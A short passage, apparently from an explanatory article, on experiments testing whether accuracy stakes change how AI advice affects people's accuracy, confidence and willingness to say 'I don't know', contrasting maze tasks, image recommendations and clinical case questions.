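A second test, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), compared decisions with and without stakes attached to accuracy. The estimates suggest that stakes made people about 6 points more accurate without AI advice and 7 points more accurate with it. Stakes also reduced the advice's effect on people's confidence, but they didn't significantly change how much the advice affected accuracy or discouraged people from suspending judgement. People may have tried harder in general without treating the AI's advice any differently.

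The result may have been different with the mazes because people could see the AI's mistakes by following its path carefully. Johnson's participants got a recommendation with no explanation and could only look at the same image for longer. When a closer look is unlikely to reveal a mistake, higher stakes give people a reason to worry without helping them check the answer.

The clinical experiments can't settle the matter, because the doctors were answering questions about written cases, not treating patients. A doctor treating a patient might be more careful but would also have less time. Patients, who have the most at stake, are usually the least able to judge a medical argument.

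What they can check is a personal fact that the advice depends on, such as whether they are taking blood thinners.
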